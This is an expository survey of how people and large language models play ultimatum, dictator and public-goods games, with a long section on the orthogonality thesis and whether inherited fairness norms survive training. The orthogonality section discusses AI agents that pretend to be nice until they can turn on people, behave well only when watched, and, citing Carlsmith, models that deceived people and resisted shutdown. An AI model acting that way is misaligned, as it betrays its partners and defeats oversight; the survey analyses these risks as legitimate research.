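# Large language models in ultimatum, dictator and public-goods games: evidence on inherited fairness norms

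## The three games and how people play them

The ultimatum game, the dictator game and the public-goods game are short experiments in which people divide money or pay into a common pool. Economists use them to find out how far people depart from self-interest when being fair costs them money. Someone who cared only about their own earnings would share nothing, or as little as the rules allow. Many people share anyway, and some give up their own money to punish a partner who does not.

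Researchers have since put the same games to large language models, which learn from very large amounts of human writing, and the models often share too. One explanation is an inherited fairness norm, meaning a tendency, acquired from human text or human-written examples, to share, reciprocate or punish unfairness. If that explanation is right, what happens to the norm when developers later train a model to succeed at tasks bears on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The models' play is judged against human play, which varies a good deal more than the usual summary ("people offer about 40 per cent") suggests.

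### Rules and selfish predictions

In the ultimatum game, one player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. For example, if the proposer offers 3 dollars out of 10, the responder can accept and leave the proposer with 7, or give up the 3 dollars to deprive the proposer of 7. A purely selfish responder would accept any positive amount, since a cent is better than nothing, and a purely selfish proposer who foresaw this would offer a cent.

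Güth and Kocher (2013), in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*, note that the one-cent prediction assumes both that players are selfish and that nobody believes empty threats. Selfishness alone is compatible with any split. If a responder is committed to rejecting anything under 4 dollars, the proposer's best offer is 4 dollars, and neither player can then gain by changing only their own strategy (a Nash equilibrium). But a selfish responder who was offered 2 dollars would lose 2 dollars by carrying out the threat. Rejections are therefore harder to reconcile with the selfish model than generous offers are, because an even split fits one of the many selfish equilibria, while no selfish player turns down money once it is offered.

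In the dictator game, one player divides the 10 dollars and the other cannot reject the split. A purely selfish player would give nothing.

In the public-goods game, each member of a group chooses how much money to keep and how much to put in a pool, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally among all members, whether or not they contributed. Suppose four players have 20 dollars each and the multiplier is 1.6. If everyone contributes everything, the pool of 80 dollars grows to 128 and each player ends with 32. If one player free-rides by contributing nothing while the other three contribute everything, the pool of 60 grows to 96 and each player receives 24, so the free-rider ends with 44 and the contributors with 24. A selfish player's choice depends on the marginal per-capita return, m, which is the multiplier divided by the group size, here 0.4. Each dollar contributed returns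 only 40 cents to the player who contributed it, whatever the others do, so a selfish player contributes nothing. Four selfish players therefore end with 20 dollars each, although they would have had 32 each if all had contributed everything.

### Ultimatums in the laboratory

In Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982), *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*, players bargained over sums of 4 to 10 German marks. Armin Falk's lecture slides, *Bargaining experiments*, report that the mean offer across 21 games was 37 per cent and that 7 proposers offered half. When the players repeated the game a week later, the mean offer fell to 32 per cent, only 2 proposers offered half, and responders rejected 5 of the 21 offers. Offers had moved slightly towards the selfish prediction but were still far from it.

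Hundreds of experiments followed. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003), in *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments*, pooled 75 results from 37 papers and 25 countries. Proposers offered 40.4 per cent on average, and responders rejected 16.2 per cent of offers. Each result is the mean of one experiment in one place, so the 40.4 per cent average does not show how much individual offers varied. In Falk's tabulation of nine samples with 875 observations, 71 per cent of offers lay between two fifths and half of the sum, and fewer than 4 per cent lay below one fifth. According to Güth and Kocher, acceptance drops towards zero quite quickly once an offer is below 20 per cent. A few responders also reject offers of more than half.

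Several details of procedure shift these numbers, and they matter for anyone who wants to hold a model's answers against them.

The size of the sum has a modest effect on how people play. Oosterbeek and colleagues expressed each sum as a share of national income per head. Going from the smallest in their data (0.0035 per cent) to the largest (17.6 per cent) lowered the offered share by less than 6 percentage points. Responders reject less often when more money is at stake, but the relative split still matters a lot to them. A 48 per cent increase in the sum lowered rejections only as much as one extra percentage point in the offer did.

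How the experimenter questions responders has a bigger effect. Responders ordinarily see one offer and accept or reject it. In the strategy method, they name the lowest offer they would accept before seeing any, and rejection rates are about 13 percentage points higher. A study that asks a model for its minimum acceptable offer should compare the reply with human replies to the same question, not with the average rejection rate of 16 per cent.

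Offers also depend on where the money comes from. In the standard game the money is a windfall, and Güth and Kocher think this is why the even split is the most common offer. When Güth and Tietz auctioned off the two roles, so that players had paid for the right to propose, even splits almost vanished and offers settled at around a third. Other experimenters gave the proposer's role to whoever scored better on a quiz, and even splits became less common there too. People seem to divide the money according to what each side has earned, and to split it evenly when neither has earned anything.

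### Fair offers and free gifts

A proposer who offers 4 dollars out of 10 may care about the responder, or may only fear rejection. Suppose a proposer cares only about money and believes that half of responders will accept 2.50 or more, while the other half will accept only 4 or more. Offering 2.50 would earn the proposer 7.50 half the time, or 3.75 on average, while offering 4 would earn 6 for certain. The proposer would therefore make an offer that looks fair for purely selfish reasons. Real responders create a similar incentive. Güth and Kocher report that, given how often responders reject offers, proposers earn the most by offering 40 to 50 per cent.

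A dictator's gift cannot be strategic in this way, because the recipient has nothing to withhold. In a single anonymous round, giving only loses the dictator money, so comparing the two games helps separate fairness from strategy. *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments* (Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues, 1994) compared them with and without real pay. In its 67 paid ultimatum games, no proposer offered less than a fifth, and 82 per cent offered between two fifths and half, by Falk's count. Dictators playing for real money kept far more, and their most common gift was zero, though a second cluster still gave about half. Forsythe and colleagues concluded that fairness alone cannot explain ultimatum offers. Fear of rejection cannot explain everything either, because the dictators who gave about half could not be rejected.

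An experiment by Bolton and Zwick isolates the effect of the threat more cleanly. In their impunity game the responder can still refuse, but only the responder loses money, and the proposer keeps the share they claimed. Falk reports that every proposer was making the selfish offer by the last five rounds. The variant is easy to overlook because its rules look almost identical to those of the ultimatum game. In *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023) tested language models as responders in this variant but called it the ultimatum game. They used it because they had trouble writing believable stories in which the proposer lost the money too. A model that refuses an offer in this version gives up its own share without punishing the proposer.

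There is no single human rate of dictator giving, because the amount depends on the instructions. When Hoffman, McCabe and Smith assured dictators that not even the experimenter could see who gave what, about 70 per cent gave nothing and almost nobody gave more than 30 per cent. Some people in ordinary dictator games are apparently generous because the experimenter is watching. The available options also matter. Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-study, the standard summary of dictator experiments, found no significant effect from letting dictators take money from the other player as well as give it. FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, reports that Zhang and Ortmann did find a significant effect when they re-examined his data in 2014, though they found the meta-study otherwise robust.

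Language models play for money they will never receive, and human players behave differently when they are not paid. When Forsythe and colleagues paid nobody, their ultimatum results failed to replicate, and the gap between the ultimatum and dictator games disappeared because people did not shift towards keeping all the imaginary money as dictators. Cameron, working in Indonesia, found that offers became less generous and rejections more frequent without payment. Oosterbeek and colleagues left hypothetical games out of their averages. Most of the human benchmarks for models therefore come from people playing for real money. Unpaid games are closer to a model's situation, but the evidence from them is thinner and less stable.

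### Whose norm?

The averages also depend on who is playing. Of the 75 results in the pooled ultimatum data, 28 came from the United States, and 64 per cent came from groups made up mainly of economics or business students. Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran the game in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers, and found much more variation. The table shows some of the figures that Falk reproduces.

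| Society | Country | Mean offer | Offers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga | Peru | 26% | 1 of 21 |
| Hadza (small camp) | Tanzania | 27% | 8 of 29 |
| Tsimané | Bolivia | 37% | 0 of 70 |
| Gnau | Papua New Guinea | 38% | 10 of 25 |
| Achuar | Ecuador | 42% | 0 of 16 |
| Au | Papua New Guinea | 43% | 8 of 30 |

The Lamalera of Indonesia made the highest average offer, 58 per cent. Rejection rates do not track average offers. Machiguenga proposers offered about a quarter and almost nobody rejected it, while the Hadza of the small camp made nearly the same offers and rejected more than a quarter of them. Gnau responders rejected 40 per cent of offers, although a student in Pittsburgh would probably have accepted the average offer they received. The samples are small, some very small, but the difference between 0 rejections in 70 games and 10 in 25 is hard to attribute to chance.

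No society in the study played as the selfish model predicts. The societies' norms differed in how large an offer was enough and whether enforcing the norm was worth a loss. Henrich and colleagues found higher offers where people rely more on buying and selling. *Social preferences across different populations*, a review of both games, cites similar findings for the dictator game, which suggests that market contact goes with more giving in general, not just more fear of rejection.

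Oosterbeek and colleagues found no significant differences in offers between regions of the world, but they had to group countries by continent to get enough observations, which hides differences within continents. Average offers in the South American societies that Henrich and colleagues visited, for example, ranged from 26 to 51 per cent. Even with countries grouped this way, Asian responders rejected offers more often than American ones. A language model that offers 40 per cent matches the mean of a pool with many students, and if it learned the habit from text, it learned from the people who write most of that text.

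### Contributions and punishment

In public-goods games, people contribute 37.7 per cent of their money on average, according to a meta-analysis cited by Affonso (2026) in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*. A selfish player would contribute nothing, and the group does best when everyone contributes everything.

An average over a whole public-goods experiment hides how contributions change from round to round. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2000), Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter had groups play several rounds and found that contributions fell over time when players could only choose how much to contribute. They then added a second stage to each round, in which players saw what the others had contributed and could pay to reduce another player's earnings. Players punished mostly the low contributors, and contributions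 rose. Selfish players would never have punished, since it cost them money and contributions for the round were already made, and because they would have expected no punishment from each other, they would have kept free-riding. Gürerk and colleagues later let people choose between a group with sanctions and one without, and researchers have since repeated that experiment with language models.

The decline has a parallel in the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player relative of the public-goods game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. In the figures Affonso collects, people cooperate about 37 per cent of the time in a single round. Over a fixed number of rounds cooperation falls, usually to between 10 and 20 per cent in the last. Comparisons between people and models should therefore specify the round, because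 a model that contributes a steady 40 per cent for ten rounds matches the human average but behaves quite unlike a human group, whose contributions fall over time.

### Inequality aversion as a formula

Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999 that much of this behaviour follows from a dislike of unequal payoffs, whether one is behind or ahead. Their utility function for two players is short. Let x be a player's own payoff and y the other player's. Then

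U = x − a · max(y − x, 0) − b · max(x − y, 0)

The number a measures how much a player dislikes having less than another player, and b how much they dislike having more. Fehr and Schmidt assume that b is no larger than a, so being behind is at least as unpleasant as being ahead by the same amount. When both are zero, the formula describes the selfish player.

Take a sum of 10 and an offer s below 5. A responder who accepts has s, the proposer has 10 − s, and the shortfall is 10 − 2s. Accepting is worth s − a(10 − 2s), and rejecting is worth 0, because both players then have nothing and nobody is behind. The responder accepts only if

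s ≥ 10a / (1 + 2a)

The lowest acceptable offer is 2.50 when a is 0.5, 3.33 when a is 1, and 4 when a is 2, and it never exceeds 5 however large a becomes. The formula thus reproduces the main facts about responders, who reject low offers and almost always accept an even split. It also accounts for the purely selfish proposer from the earlier example, who offers 4 to a responder with an a of 2 even with a b of zero.

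For a dictator who gives g, up to half, the lead is 10 − 2g and the utility is 10 − g − b(10 − 2g), which rearranges to 10(1 − b) + (2b − 1)g. If b is below 0.5, the coefficient on g is negative, so each unit given away lowers utility and the dictator keeps all 10. If b is above 0.5, each unit raises utility until the split is even. Giving more than half lowers utility whatever the value of b, since the dictator would lose money and also fall behind. A dictator's gifts therefore carry information about b, while a responder's rejections in the ultimatum game carry information about a. A proposer's offer depends on both b and the proposer's guess about the responder's a.

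With more than two players, the formula averages a player's shortfalls and leads relative to the others. Suppose everyone else in a public-goods game contributes in full and one player holds back a single unit. That player gains 1 − m and everybody else loses m, so the player ends up ahead of each of them by 1, which the formula counts as a loss of b. Holding back is therefore worthwhile only if b is less than 1 − m, or 0.6 in the four-player example. If the others contribute nothing, paying in a unit costs the player 1 − m and also puts them behind, so nobody does it. People with a high b will contribute as long as the rest do, but a few free-riders can be enough to make them stop, which is one plausible explanation for the decline in contributions.

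The model is too simple in two ways that matter here. First, a dictator in this linear form gives either nothing or half (except when b is exactly 0.5), while many real dictators give something in between. Second, the formula depends only on the final payoffs. Van Damme, Binmore and colleagues (2014) point out in *How Werner Güth's ultimatum game shaped our understanding of social behavior* that responders accept a 9-to-1 split more readily when chance produced it, or when the rules left the proposer no fairer option. The payoffs are the same in these cases, but people also respond to what they think the other player intended, which a and b cannot express.

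Players can also care about fairness without showing it in their play. In an experiment by Prasnikar and Roth, nine proposers competed to have one responder accept their offer out of 10 dollars. The average offer was 8.90 dollars at the start, according to Falk, and offers quickly rose to nearly the whole sum. Selfish players would bid this way, but so would inequality-averse ones, because a proposer who refuses to bid higher gets nothing and someone else's high bid is accepted anyway. Selfish-looking play in one game is therefore weak evidence that a player doesn't care about fairness.

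### Where a model could acquire the norm

Developers usually build a language model in stages. The first stage is text prediction, in which the model learns to continue passages from a vast collection of writing. This produces a base model. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on examples of the desired answers, and preference training makes it more likely to give answers that people, or a model of their judgments, prefer. In task-reward reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks that a program or another measure can score, such as mathematics problems with known results, and the training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before they answer, get much of their training this way.

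Human norms could enter at any stage before task-reward training. The training text contains people sharing, haggling and complaining about bad deals. It also contains reports of the experiments. Güth and Kocher counted more than 24,000 search results for "ultimatum bargaining" in the scholarly literature by 2013. A base model might therefore offer 40 per cent because it has learned a general habit of sharing, or because it has learned that people in this game offer 40 per cent. In fine-tuning, the people who write the example answers can pass on their own sense of what is decent, and in preference training, raters can reward answers that sound considerate. If the score in task-reward training measures only success, it doesn't favour fairness for its own sake, though fairness may still raise the score where the task involves partners who can retaliate.

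Results from released models suggest that text prediction alone does not determine how much a model cooperates. Affonso compared 25 models from seven developers and found cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma between 1.5 and 71.5 per cent. The rate fell from 50.3 to 1.5 per cent across successive generations of OpenAI's small models and rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent across those of Google's Flash line. Affonso interprets this as evidence that models learn cooperative norms from text and that later training changes how strongly those norms affect their behaviour. That is plausible, since the large developers presumably train on much the same text. But successive models also differ in size, data and several kinds of training, so the comparison cannot show which stage caused the change.

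## What the orthogonality argument says about fairness

In Affonso's comparison, cooperation fell across OpenAI's small models and rose across Google's, although both lines presumably became more capable. This is consistent with the orthogonality thesis. But the thesis is about which minds are possible, and people often draw stronger conclusions about fairness from it than it can support.

### Three claims under one name

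The orthogonality argument takes its name from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and finding ways to achieve goals. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve a final one. Bostrom's examples of final goals are deliberately pointless, such as counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or making as many paperclips as possible. He allows a few exceptions. For example, a very simple mind may lack the memory for complicated goals, and a mind that strongly wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

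Bostrom brings up fairness early in the paper, when he says that intelligent aliens with a social life might resent free-riders and care about their reputations because evolution would have shaped them as it shaped people. An artificial mind, he says, need not care about such things for their own sake.

At least three claims about fairness go by the name of orthogonality. The possibility claim is that a highly capable mind with no concern for fairness could exist. Bostrom argues for this, and adds in a footnote that a combination of intelligence and goals can be logically possible without being easy to build. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article from an online reference work, distinguishes a weak form of the claim from a strong one. The weak form says that for any achievable goal, some possible agent pursues it. The strong form adds that such an agent need not be twisted or inefficient.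 If aliens paid a million dollars for every paperclip, people would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of them, and a mind that wanted paperclips for their own sake could reason in the same way. Similarly, anyone can work out that free-riding earns more in a public-goods game when m is below 1, and a mind that wanted only money could do the same calculation and act on it.

The no-guarantee claim is that making a mind more intelligent does not by itself make it fair. This goes further than the possibility claim, because unfair geniuses could exist even if intelligence usually made minds fairer, just as some smokers live to 100 although smoking shortens lives.

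The forecast is that current training methods will probably produce capable minds without fairness. Whether this is true depends on developers, data and algorithms. Arbital's article says that orthogonality implies nothing about which AIs researchers would want to build, and that the space of possible designs also includes nice AIs. Bostrom leans towards the forecast when he writes that an AI with a simple goal would be easier to build than one with human-like values. That was a reasonable guess in 2012. But text prediction now gives developers a system that imitates human preferences before anyone has specified a goal, and it is far from obvious how they would train such a system to care only about paperclips.

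Many readers take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated", which makes it easy to move from the claim that an intelligent system could be unfair to the forecast that it probably will be. A fair mind would be very unlikely if developers drew minds at random from all the possible ones, but they train them instead, so the case for the forecast has to come from how training works.

### Fairness that pays

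A player's fairness is instrumental if it shares because sharing earns more in the end, and intrinsic if it shares because it cares about the other player's interests for their own sake. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes niceness in the intrinsic sense in an essay on how to treat agents with different values. A nice agent gives other agents' preferences some weight in their own right, even when it is strong enough to ignore them. His example is a person who wakes up in an alien civilisation, could get away with killing everyone, and doesn't. The dictator game is a much milder version of this situation.

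A player that wants only money can look very fair while others have power over it. In a public-goods game with an m of 0.4, each unit contributed costs the contributor 0.60. If the other players punish free-riding so that each unit held back leads to an expected loss of 0.80, the player contributes everything. If the experimenter then removes the punishment stage, the player contributes nothing in the next round, although its goal hasn't changed. Bostrom warns that, on a larger scale, an agent that behaves well because this helps it calculate the decimals of pi will turn on people once it expects more decimals from doing so. Arbital includes "Pretend to be nice (for now)" among the strategies of a clever paperclip maximiser.

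A weak optimiser might keep contributing after punishment has ended, because it fails to detect the change or because following a simple habit is easier than working out when to contribute. A stronger optimiser detects more of the cases where fairness loses it money and stops being fair in them, until it is fair only when fairness is profitable.

This happens because money is the player's whole goal. If the goal is instead the Fehr-Schmidt formula with b above 0.5, an equally strong optimiser splits a dictator's sum evenly, and more skill only makes it better at finding the even split when the payoffs are complicated. The optimiser would also have a reason to protect its concern for fairness, since it would expect to act less fairly without that concern. Arbital's example is Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because taking it would lead him to kill people.

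The orthogonality argument yields a clear prediction about trained models only when fairness lowers the reward in training. In task-reward reinforcement learning, the training process does the optimising, so a habit of sharing should fade if it lowers the score. If the habit never affects the score, as when all the tasks are mathematics problems, it faces no direct pressure and may survive. Whether the trained model itself pursues high scores is a separate question.

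Instrumental fairness can also become intrinsic. A selfish responder in the ultimatum game gets a cent, because the proposer doesn't believe its threat to reject. Suppose the responder could rewrite its own goals and show the proposer the result. If it gave itself a real dislike of getting less than the proposer, with an a of 2, it would accept nothing below 4 dollars out of 10. A proposer who knew this would offer 4, leaving the responder 3.99 dollars better off by its original, selfish goal.

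Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, base a general objection to the orthogonality thesis on cases like this. They argue that an artificial agent would change its goals to make its promises and threats believable, and that the changes would depend on its intelligence, so goals and intelligence would not vary independently. In the story that opens their paper, a paperclip maximiser gives weight to its programmers' wishes, and later to humanity's, while people can still switch it off. It still spares humanity after it becomes too powerful to stop, because its goals really have changed.

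The objection works only where other agents matter to the agent changing its goals and can at least partly observe those goals. Miller and colleagues accept that the orthogonality thesis holds in full for an agent that is by far the most powerful. Bostrom had already allowed that an agent might adopt keeping promises as a final goal so that others would trust it. A dictator who will never depend on the recipient has no such reason to change goals, and a language model in an ordinary game experiment cannot rewrite itself or show its partner its goals.

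### An accident of evolution?

Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, has an argument about training that supports the forecast. He was replying to people who expect AIs to become kind for roughly the reasons humans did. They argue that caring about others is useful when others can check that it is real, and that people who only pretend to care do less well, which is why psychopaths have not taken over.

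Soares agrees that niceness was useful to our ancestors, presumably because it won them allies and trust, and eventually more children. But an agent can also win trust by building a record of honesty, making its reasoning easy to inspect, or merging with its allies. Even agents that win trust by adopting some of each other's goals can differ in how much of another's goals they adopt, how long they stay patient and what they count as cheating. People settled these details in a way that suited their ancestors' surroundings and their own brains, and Soares expects that a very different mind would settle them in a way people would not recognise as nice. The results from small-scale societies give this some support, since people with the same kind of brain differ a lot in which offers they reject, although no society in that study played selfishly.

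Soares suspects that empathy in particular depends on a quirk of human brains. People plausibly use the same machinery to understand others as to understand themselves, so imagining someone else's pain is itself unpleasant. An AI might understand people in a very different way and never develop empathy. If it did acquire some niceness in training, it might lose it later by thinking about itself. For example, it could notice that it is only nice to people in front of its camera, and remove the inconsistency by dropping the niceness instead of extending it to everyone. Soares uses this story to illustrate how small differences in the way a mind settles its internal conflicts can lead to large differences in what it wants, and he doesn't claim that the story itself is likely.

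The orthogonality argument is a good reason to doubt that an agent trained from scratch, with rewards for getting along with others, would develop human norms of fairness, but language models are first trained on human writing.

### Starting from human text

In an essay that is partly a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, Carlsmith points out that text prediction teaches a model human concepts very early. Natural selection could not make people want to spread their genes as such, because until recently people had no concept of genetic fitness. A language model, by contrast, has learned the human concepts of honesty and helpfulness (and, one might add, of a fair share) before developers start to shape its behaviour. Carlsmith grants that a system can understand a concept without caring about it, but he thinks that learning the concept early makes it more likely to end up in the system's motives.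 He also argues that researchers who treat a model's bad behaviour in unfamiliar situations as a sign that alignment is hard should treat good behaviour there as a sign that it is easier.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, goes much further and concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models. He argues that a mind has too many possibilities to check them all against its goal. A chess game with 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has about 4 × 10^88 possible sequences, and a 500-word answer written with a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10^2000. A mind therefore needs a filter that picks out what is relevant, and in living things that filter is values. Language models get theirs from human writing, most of which recommends things that readers find acceptable, so they learn knowledge and values together. In his view, a model asked to design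 a paperclip factory would never suggest using people as raw material, because nothing in human writing makes that a plausible next step.

Heylighen is right that models pick up values along with facts, and this is a strong reason to reject the picture of a mind drawn at random. But a model doesn't need moral values to narrow down the enormous number of possible sequences of moves. Chess programs do this with a learned sense of which positions lead to a win, without any concern for the opponent. Training on a money reward could similarly teach a model which moves earn the most. Human writing is also less uniformly fair than it would have to be for his argument to hold, since it includes the textbook solution in which a rational proposer offers a cent. Heylighen thinks models have no motive to mislead people, while Carlsmith mentions models that have deceived people and resisted being shut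 down, mostly in pursuit of goals humans can understand. Heylighen himself warns that AIs could evolve values that conflict with human ones if something selected them for their ability to reproduce independently.

Bostrom anticipated part of this reply. He thought that a digital mind made from a human template, such as a detailed copy of a brain, might inherit human motives, but he warned that the copying or later enhancement could corrupt those motives. A language model is a looser copy, because it learns from what people have written and has none of the brain machinery that Soares thinks empathy depends on. Task-reward training is a later enhancement of the kind that might corrupt any motives the model inherited.

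### How human-like fairness needs to be

How much a small distortion of an inherited norm in later training matters depends on the AI's job. An old worry in AI safety is that a very powerful AI pursuing slightly wrong values as hard as it can would create a worthless world. Carlsmith accepts this for AIs that pursue long-term outcomes with nobody able to correct them, but he doesn't think developers should build those. He would rather have AIs that follow instructions and refuse any chance to seize power or escape control. Such AIs need motives about which actions to reject, and those motives can be quite unlike human ones as long as the AI behaves safely in the situations it actually meets. He compares these AIs to image classifiers, which make mistakes no person would make but are still reliable enough to use.

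By this standard, a model could have an odd fairness norm and still be safe to bargain with. It might offer everyone exactly 45 per cent, for reasons no human would share. The oddness of the norm matters less than whether the model keeps treating its partner decently in new circumstances, especially when the partner can no longer retaliate.

Carlsmith, who wrote the essay in a personal capacity shortly before joining the AI developer Anthropic, also has reservations. He thinks it quite plausible that current models already have strange motives, and strange motives make it harder to predict what a model will do in a new case. He is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares, but he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with alien motives.

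### Would a more intelligent mind see that fairness is right?

Some critics reject the no-guarantee claim because they believe a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover moral truths and follow them. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, an online essay, uses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit that Bostrom also discusses. A man cares about his future pain unless it falls on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony on a Tuesday over a slight ache on any other day. The essay argues that if he were fully rational, he would realise that the day makes no difference, and that a mind far more intelligent than any human would likewise realise that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* gives moral realism, the view that there are moral truths of this kind, a probability of about 85 per cent, and gives the orthogonality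 thesis roughly even odds.

Bostrom answers that the man could still be superb at planning, which is all Bostrom means by intelligence. He argues that even if moral truths exist and move everyone who fully understands them, a mind might plan perfectly but lack what it needs to understand them. The essay replies that reasoning is general, so a mind that can work out mathematics should be able to work out morality too.

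It probably could, but Arbital's answer seems right to me to be the decisive one here: 

a paperclip maximiser could predict everything people would say about right and wrong and never use that knowledge to choose what to do, because it picks its actions by how many paperclips they produce. The essay mentions that GPT-4 discusses morality as coherently as anything else, but a model can talk sensibly about fairness and still keep all the money.

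Even if the objection succeeded, the result might not be fair play. A mind that discovered that pleasure is what matters would divide 10 dollars to produce the most pleasure, which could mean giving everything to the player who would enjoy it more. The objection would gain support if models became fairer as they became more capable, without being trained to be fair. But the model generations that Affonso compared moved in opposite directions, which suggests that the developers' choices mattered more than capability.

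### What competition would favour

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from 2026, accepts both the possibility claim and the no-guarantee claim, but disputes the idea that an AI which keeps improving itself would hold on to a petty goal it happened to pick up in training, such as making paperclips. It argues that as the AI came to understand the world in new terms, it would have to keep working out what "paperclip" meant in those terms. Rivals that valued intelligence and open options directly would not have to do this, and would win over time. The essay points to human history, in which drives for status and exploration have led to rockets and abstract mathematics.

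Most of this is compatible with the thesis as Arbital states it, which requires only that at least one possible agent has a given goal, not that every way of making agents could produce one. The difficulty of keeping a goal does bear on the strong form, because Arbital counts any special difficulty in keeping a goal such as paperclips as evidence against it. But fairness would also be difficult to keep, since an AI that came to see the world very differently would have to work out again who counts as a player and what counts as a share. An AI with a petty goal might also win early and face no more rivals. The essay treats this as the strongest objection to its argument, and replies that staying in control would itself demand more and more intelligence.

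The essay gives little reason to expect agents to stay fair. It predicts that minds will converge on the pursuit of intelligence, but not that they will keep human morality. If it is right, competition could erode intrinsic fairness, as it could other inherited goals, and leave agents fair only towards those who can retaliate. Miller and colleagues expect fierce competition to push agents towards goals that make others treat them well, but they assume that rivals can partly observe each other's goals. For now, developers and customers select agents, and Heylighen notes that they select for usefulness. That need not favour fairness to third parties, since a customer may well prefer an agent that drives a hard bargain on their behalf.

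### What game results could show

The table shows how four possible results would bear on the three claims.

| Result | Possibility: a capable, unfair mind could exist | No guarantee: intelligence alone does not produce fairness | Forecast: current training will probably yield unfair minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models play fairly | Untouched | Untouched | Weakened slightly |
| Fairness declines under task reward while ability holds up | Supported | Supported | Supported |
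| Fairness survives task reward, even where it costs reward | Untouched | Untouched | Weakened |
| Models are fair only to players who can retaliate | Supported | Supported | Supported |

Fair play in base models would show that a model can learn a norm from text, but it would reveal little about how the model behaves after further training. A decline under task reward, such as the loss of cooperation in models rewarded for their own winnings, supports the forecast mainly for that kind of training. Fairness that survives training counts against the forecast only if being fair reduced the model's reward, because otherwise nothing in the training discouraged it. To find out whether a model is fair only to players who can retaliate, researchers have to compare games that differ in the partner's power and otherwise as little as possible. Even then, a model that shares in the dictator game may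 be responding to signs that it is being watched, as some human dictators apparently do.

Experiments on particular models cannot weaken the possibility claim, because it only requires that one capable and unfair mind could exist. Refuting it would require showing that no mind can be both capable and unfair. A thousand fair models would show that fair minds are possible, which Bostrom never denied, but the next design could still be unfair. A single capable and unfair model confirms the claim at that model's level of ability, though not for the far more intelligent minds Bostrom had in view.

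Experiments could in principle count against the claim that capability does not guarantee fairness, but they would have to show fairness increasing with capability in systems that had learned nothing about fairness from people. Language models are poorly suited to that test because they all learn from human text.

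## How language models divide money and answer unfair offers

Aher, Arriaga and Kalai were among the first to have language models play such games. In a study released in 2022 and published at a conference in 2023, they had models simulate many different people to repeat human experiments, including the ultimatum game. In 2023, according to *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), John Horton proposed using models in place of people in classic economics experiments and reproduced several known human results this way. Brookins and DeBacker (2024) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early OpenAI model, the dictator game and the prisoner's dilemma, and told it to answer as an undergraduate so they could compare it with students. Mei, Xie and colleagues (2024) had several OpenAI models play a wider set of games to see whether the models' choices could pass for human ones. The early models often gave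 away money that a selfish player would have kept. But these studies covered few models, mostly from one developer, and later models differed greatly from one another.

### Four models compared with people

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, reused the games and human data of Mei and colleagues to test four newer models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B. The last two are small models, with about 8 billion and 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The researchers collected 100 valid answers from each model in each role.

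As dictators dividing 100 dollars with a partner who had no say, all the models except Llama gave away more than people did, and GPT-4o gave exactly 50 dollars every time. As proposers in the ultimatum game, where the partner could refuse, only Qwen offered detectably more than people. GPT-4o and DeepSeek therefore probably raised their offers by less than people, who usually offer a good deal more when the other player can refuse.

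Wang and colleagues looked only at the first round of the public-goods game. DeepSeek put exactly half its money into the pool every time, more than people contributed on average. Qwen contributed less than people, and the other two models did not differ reliably from them. Qwen's results are hard to explain by general generosity, because it gave more than people in both bargaining games but less when the money went into a pool that grew.

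GPT-4o and DeepSeek also varied less than people, while Llama varied about as much. On a scale where 1 is the full range of possible choices, the standard deviation across the games averaged 0.23 for people, 0.05 for GPT-4o, 0.03 for DeepSeek and 0.22 for Llama. Wang and colleagues also ran a kind of Turing test, in which they drew one choice by a model and one by a person and checked which was more common among people. GPT-4o passed in every game. The test is lenient, because a model that always gives the most popular human answer would win or tie every comparison, even though no group of people behaves so uniformly.

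### Comparing offers with gifts

Because the recipient in a dictator game cannot refuse, subtracting the average dictator gift from the average ultimatum offer roughly measures how much of the offer is made to avoid refusal. Human averages are usually about 40 per cent for offers and 28 per cent for gifts, a gap of 12 points.

The gap should never be negative for a player with settled preferences. Let U(s) be how much the player values a split that gives the other person s, and p(s) the chance that a responder accepts it. A dictator chooses the gift g with the highest U. A proposer gets nothing after a refusal, so it chooses the offer with the highest p(s) × U(s). Any offer below g has a U no higher than U(g), and responders are no more likely to accept it, so the proposer gains nothing by offering less than g. This holds for a selfish player, whose g is zero, and for a strongly inequality-averse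 one, whose g is half.

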